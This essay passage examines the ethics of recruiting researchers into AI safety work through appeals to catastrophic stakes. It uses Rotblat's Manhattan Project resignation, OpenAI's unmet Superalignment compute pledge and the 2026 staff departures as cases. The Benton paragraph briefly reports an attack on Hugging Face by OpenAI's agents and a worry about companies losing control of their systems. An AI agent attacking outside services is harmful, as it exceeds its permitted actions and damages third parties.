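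They should also ask a small random sample how the email struck them. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* uses a standard set of statements for this, including "The message tried to manipulate me" and "The message tried to pressure me". A pilot should check that the questions can detect a change of opinion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) does this by giving one group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks from AI, to see whether a single reading session can produce a detectable shift.

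A single email is a weak form of moral appeal. Tim Gowers received his request from Jacob Tsimerman, a colleague he respected, and a trial with strangers can't measure the effect of such a request. A second trial could randomly vary what visiting speakers say in departments where they have friends. The papers would take three years, which is too long for a recruiter who expects a catastrophe within one, but the replies and the answers about pressure would arrive within weeks.

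## Researchers who joined out of moral concern and later left

A trial like this would count Professor Haddad as a success if she published alignment research within three years. By then the organization that recruited her might have underfunded her project or dropped the commitments that made her trust it. She would have given up her grants and her standing in another field because someone told her that everyone's life was at stake. What do the people who told her that owe her? A physicist on the project that built the first atomic bomb gave one of the best accounts of this position.

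### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, but according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial programme. The Americans didn't know this. Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent an intelligence mission to find out how far the Germans had got.

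Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, began to doubt the project while he still thought Germany might build a bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that the remark betrayed an ally. *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, quotes his explanation that he kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he asked to go home.

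The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying for the Soviets. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. But he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

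So colleagues who had joined for the same reason as Rotblat could not learn from his departure that the reason no longer applied. Many of them would probably have stayed anyway. From conversations before and long after he left, Rotblat gathered that people most often stayed out of curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people scientists with a social conscience, and thought most of the other scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Rotblat was writing forty years later about people who had made the opposite choice, so he may not have described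 their motives as they would have.

The war with Japan was at least a new reason to continue, which a physicist could weigh as he had once weighed the German threat. Curiosity is more awkward for those who want to recruit through research, because it can keep people working on a problem after they have lost their original reason for starting. An employer therefore can't assume that recruits who stay still accept the reason they were given.

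### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team in "Introducing Superalignment", written by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. They warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, said that nobody knew how to control it, and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. They particularly wanted machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. Their announcement resembled the email to Haddad without the blame or the Friday deadline. They also promised that OpenAI would give the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

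The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and acquired another 300 over the next four years, it would have owed the team 20 units out of 400, or 5%. A recruit who remembered the pledge as "a fifth of OpenAI's computing power" would have expected four times as much.

The team apparently didn't get even the smaller amount. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The company also never clearly explained to the team how it calculated the 20%, so a researcher would have had difficulty proving that it had broken its promise.

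Leike had resigned a few days before that report. He said he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research. But he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue working on AI safety.

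OpenAI's claims to recruits about the stakes were as true in 2024 as in 2023, but by then the recruits could do less about them there. If OpenAI had told the team in the first few months that the pledged computing power wasn't coming, its members could have protested together or looked for another employer while most of the four years remained. Nobody has reported how many of them had joined because of the pledge.

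Daniel Kokotajlo did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. After resigning, he said he had joined hoping the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that it never did. An employer isn't responsible for every hope its recruits bring. But if a manager had noticed that hope in an interview and knew of no plan to do this, the honest thing would have been to say so.

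### The departures of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is the most famous departure of this kind, but he worked on making models more capable, not on safety. *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese account of interviews with eight former employees of AI companies that New York Magazine published on 5 October, reports that his work at OpenAI at first felt much like any other mathematical research. He thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), a blogger's second-hand report, attributes the move mainly to Anthropic's reputation for safety. Coxon is therefore at most a partial example of a researcher who joined out of moral concern and later left.

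Explaining why he left, he accused OpenAI's staff of not grasping what was at stake for civilization, and Anthropic's of understanding it but being "locked in a race to get there first", Nolan reported. According to Huxiu, he decided to leave after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the coming year. He had assumed that society as a whole would be taking AI seriously by the time superintelligence was close, but he found that some people at the company no longer expected regulation in time, let alone international cooperation.

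His complaint about Anthropic was mostly a prediction. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he thought anyone under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, so he had no stake in Anthropic's share price. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticized both companies.

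Joe Benton did work on safety, and had left Anthropic about two weeks before he explained why in a post on 11 September. He had planned to write it later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it sooner. Benton was careful not to single out his former employer, though he thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. His main worry was that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He didn't expect governments to find the will to restrain AI while only the companies could see what was happening, so he chose METR, where he could help show that outside checks are possible. He doesn't say in the post why he had joined Anthropic.

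David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team soon afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he had led its work on transparency and wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear plants. The eight people New York Magazine interviewed included Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, and Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research there and worried most about people losing their jobs. Others objected to military contracts.

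| Who left | What is known about why they joined | Stated reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Thought it the best place for alignment research | Disagreed with its leaders about priorities |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Hoped it would invest more in safety as AI advanced | Stopped believing it would act responsibly |
| Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | Not reported | Later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies from outside |
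| Benton, Anthropic, 2026 | Not stated, but he worked on safety | Wanted independent checks on the companies |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Reportedly its reputation for safety | Did not want to take part in the race |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Not reported | Constant rush from one release to the next |

Only the first two people in the table have clearly said that they joined because of a hope about safety and that the company disappointed it. Journalists also have more reason to interview people who left over a principle than people who stayed contentedly or left for a better salary, so these cases don't indicate how often moral recruits come to regret joining. People can leave a company without leaving the cause, as Kokotajlo, Brundage and Benton did by continuing their work from outside.

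### What the companies and their staff reply

The companies acknowledge the danger. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the companies argue that none of them can safely slow down alone, so governments, rivals or outside institutions must restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

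A safety researcher who accepts this has good reasons to stay. She can study the newest models before outsiders see them, and she hears about problems while there is still time to fix them. Coxon admitted that staying also helps people cope with feeling powerless, since they can at least watch the next model being trained. People can mistake that comfort for influence, but some insiders do have influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes senior researchers as reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic from within.

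Two people who tried this at OpenAI were less encouraging. Kokotajlo recalled that its leaders were very good at listening to everyone's concerns, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. Robinson, who had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier model releases, said that he and his colleagues were too busy with the next release to think about fundamental change. The physicists who stayed on the Manhattan Project faced similar limits. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues petitioned President Truman to restrict the use of the bomb, but the petition didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima, which Rotblat's resignation had also failed to prevent.

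Evan Hubinger, who had managed Benton at Anthropic, gave the frankest statement by anyone who stayed. In the reply to Coxon in which he estimated the risk of extinction, he wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". He also wrote, in a passage Antonin quotes, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

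Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is trying its best, and Hubinger has an obvious reason to think so. His admission about the plan deserves more weight because it embarrasses the company that pays him. A researcher could read it as a reason to join, since someone has to make the plan, or as a reason to stay away, if she thinks Anthropic will build superintelligence whether or not it has one. Either way, she would know about the missing plan before deciding, whereas the Superalignment recruits didn't know how much computing power they would actually get.

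### When an honest appeal becomes misleading

In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), the English Court of Appeal let a buyer cancel the purchase of a medical practice because the doctor selling it should have corrected a statement that had stopped being true. He had accurately told the buyer that the practice brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time the buyer signed, about four months later, most of the patients had gone.

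That rule covers changes before people sign, but a recruit's reasons for joining usually stop being true afterwards, when she is still deciding whether to stay. If her employer knows she is staying because of something that is no longer true, and keeps quiet so that she won't leave, it is using her false belief to get her work, even if nobody lied to her at the start. The employer owes her more than it owes someone who joined for the salary, because the salary is still paid when the safety plan changes. Haddad joined for the plan, and she can't simply go back to her old research group as it was when she left.

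The three organizations handled changes like this differently. The Manhattan Project concealed Rotblat's reason for leaving, though it could at least cite wartime secrecy. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI let its pledge lapse without telling the people who had relied on it. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic once promised to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks, and has since removed that pledge. Anthropic made the change openly in February 2026. Someone who had joined in 2024 because of the pledge lost an important reason for being there, but could find that out and leave. This does not apply to Coxon, who joined three months after the change.

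Some appeals can't be falsified by events. Kokotajlo used the phrase "moral debt" for an argument he had often heard at AI companies, roughly that the company must first gather power and credibility and can then use them to do good. The company can always put off doing that good while a competitor is still in the race. A recruit who joins because of this argument will never be able to say when it failed, unless someone has said in advance what good the company will do and by when.

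Urgency can also make people accept terms they would otherwise question. When Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI made keeping his vested equity conditional on signing an agreement not to criticize the company. He refused, and eventually kept the equity. Kelsey Piper reported for Vox in May 2024 that in two cases the agreement had expired after seven days. Critics of the email to Haddad call this kind of time pressure manipulative. OpenAI dropped the condition once it became public. People probably signed more because of money than moral urgency. But employees who believed the company was making decisions for all of humanity had an unusually strong reason to keep the right to criticize it, and perhaps had not thought to ask about that right when they joined.

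Coxon said that Anthropic's staff called themselves ants and would quickly move to duller, less prestigious jobs if the mission needed it. That is fine if the mission is what they think it is. But a person who has put aside her own interests for a cause is badly placed to notice that the cause has changed, and her employer is under less pressure to tell her because she isn't asking for anything.

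Anthropic also held confidential meetings with religious thinkers about the moral character of its models. Several participants came away unsure how their advice would affect the company's decisions. The Catholic writer Luke Burgis had declined an invitation to take part unpaid because he suspected that the company had already chosen its direction and wanted religious credibility for it. He may have been wrong, but any recruit should ask, as he did, whether the people whose consciences an organization appeals to can change what it does.

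### What an employer should disclose

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter that addressed part of this problem (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. Benton wants companies to tell the public how fast their systems are improving, how close they are to AI that improves itself, and what has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. He also wants outside assessors to check their safety frameworks against minimum standards.

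These proposals would help recruits too, but Haddad wouldn't learn from them whether her own reasons for joining still held. For that, an employer would need to write down what it had led her to rely on and report back to her about it.

| What she relied on | What to tell her before she accepts | What to tell her later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources for safety work | The amount, how the company will measure it, and by when | What the team received each quarter, and any request the leaders refused |
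| A promise to stop if the danger grows | Which findings would trigger it and who decides | Any proposal to weaken it, before the decision, with the reasons |
| A plan for making AI safe | Whether one exists, and what the senior safety staff doubt about it | Any serious loss of confidence in it |
| A say in decisions | Which releases safety staff can delay or block | When leaders overruled them |
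| Freedom to speak | The exact terms for leaving, including any effect on equity | Any change to those terms, with no penalty for refusing it |

A company can withhold details that would help competitors or hackers, such as those of a training method, and still tell its safety team that the team will get half the computing power it expected. If even that has to stay secret from the team, the company should warn researchers before they join that it may withhold such things. Plans change constantly, and the company doesn't need to report every change. A reasonable rule is that a recruiter should tell a researcher when something he used to persuade her stops being true.

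The same duty applies to small organizations and to recruiters who employ nobody. When Yoshua Bengio urged researchers to leave frontier AI companies, he mentioned a plan to raise billions for safer AI. If the money doesn't come, he should tell anyone who left a job because of that plan. If Haddad's correspondent lowers his estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%, he should write to her again, even if the letter is awkward. Haddad has a similar duty to the students who followed her into alignment, who have less to fall back on than she does.

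Telling people is of little use if they can't afford to act on what they hear. After Kokotajlo left OpenAI, someone told him that he was nothing now and asked who would protect him. A funder that recruits a professor from another field could set aside a year's money for her to return to it, whatever her reason for leaving. A company could let equity vest monthly from the first day, so that nobody has to choose between speaking out and receiving pay due two months later. When a recruit says she no longer believes in the project, her manager can argue with her about the facts, but he shouldn't tell her that people will die if she leaves unless he would have said the same to a stranger who was free to check.
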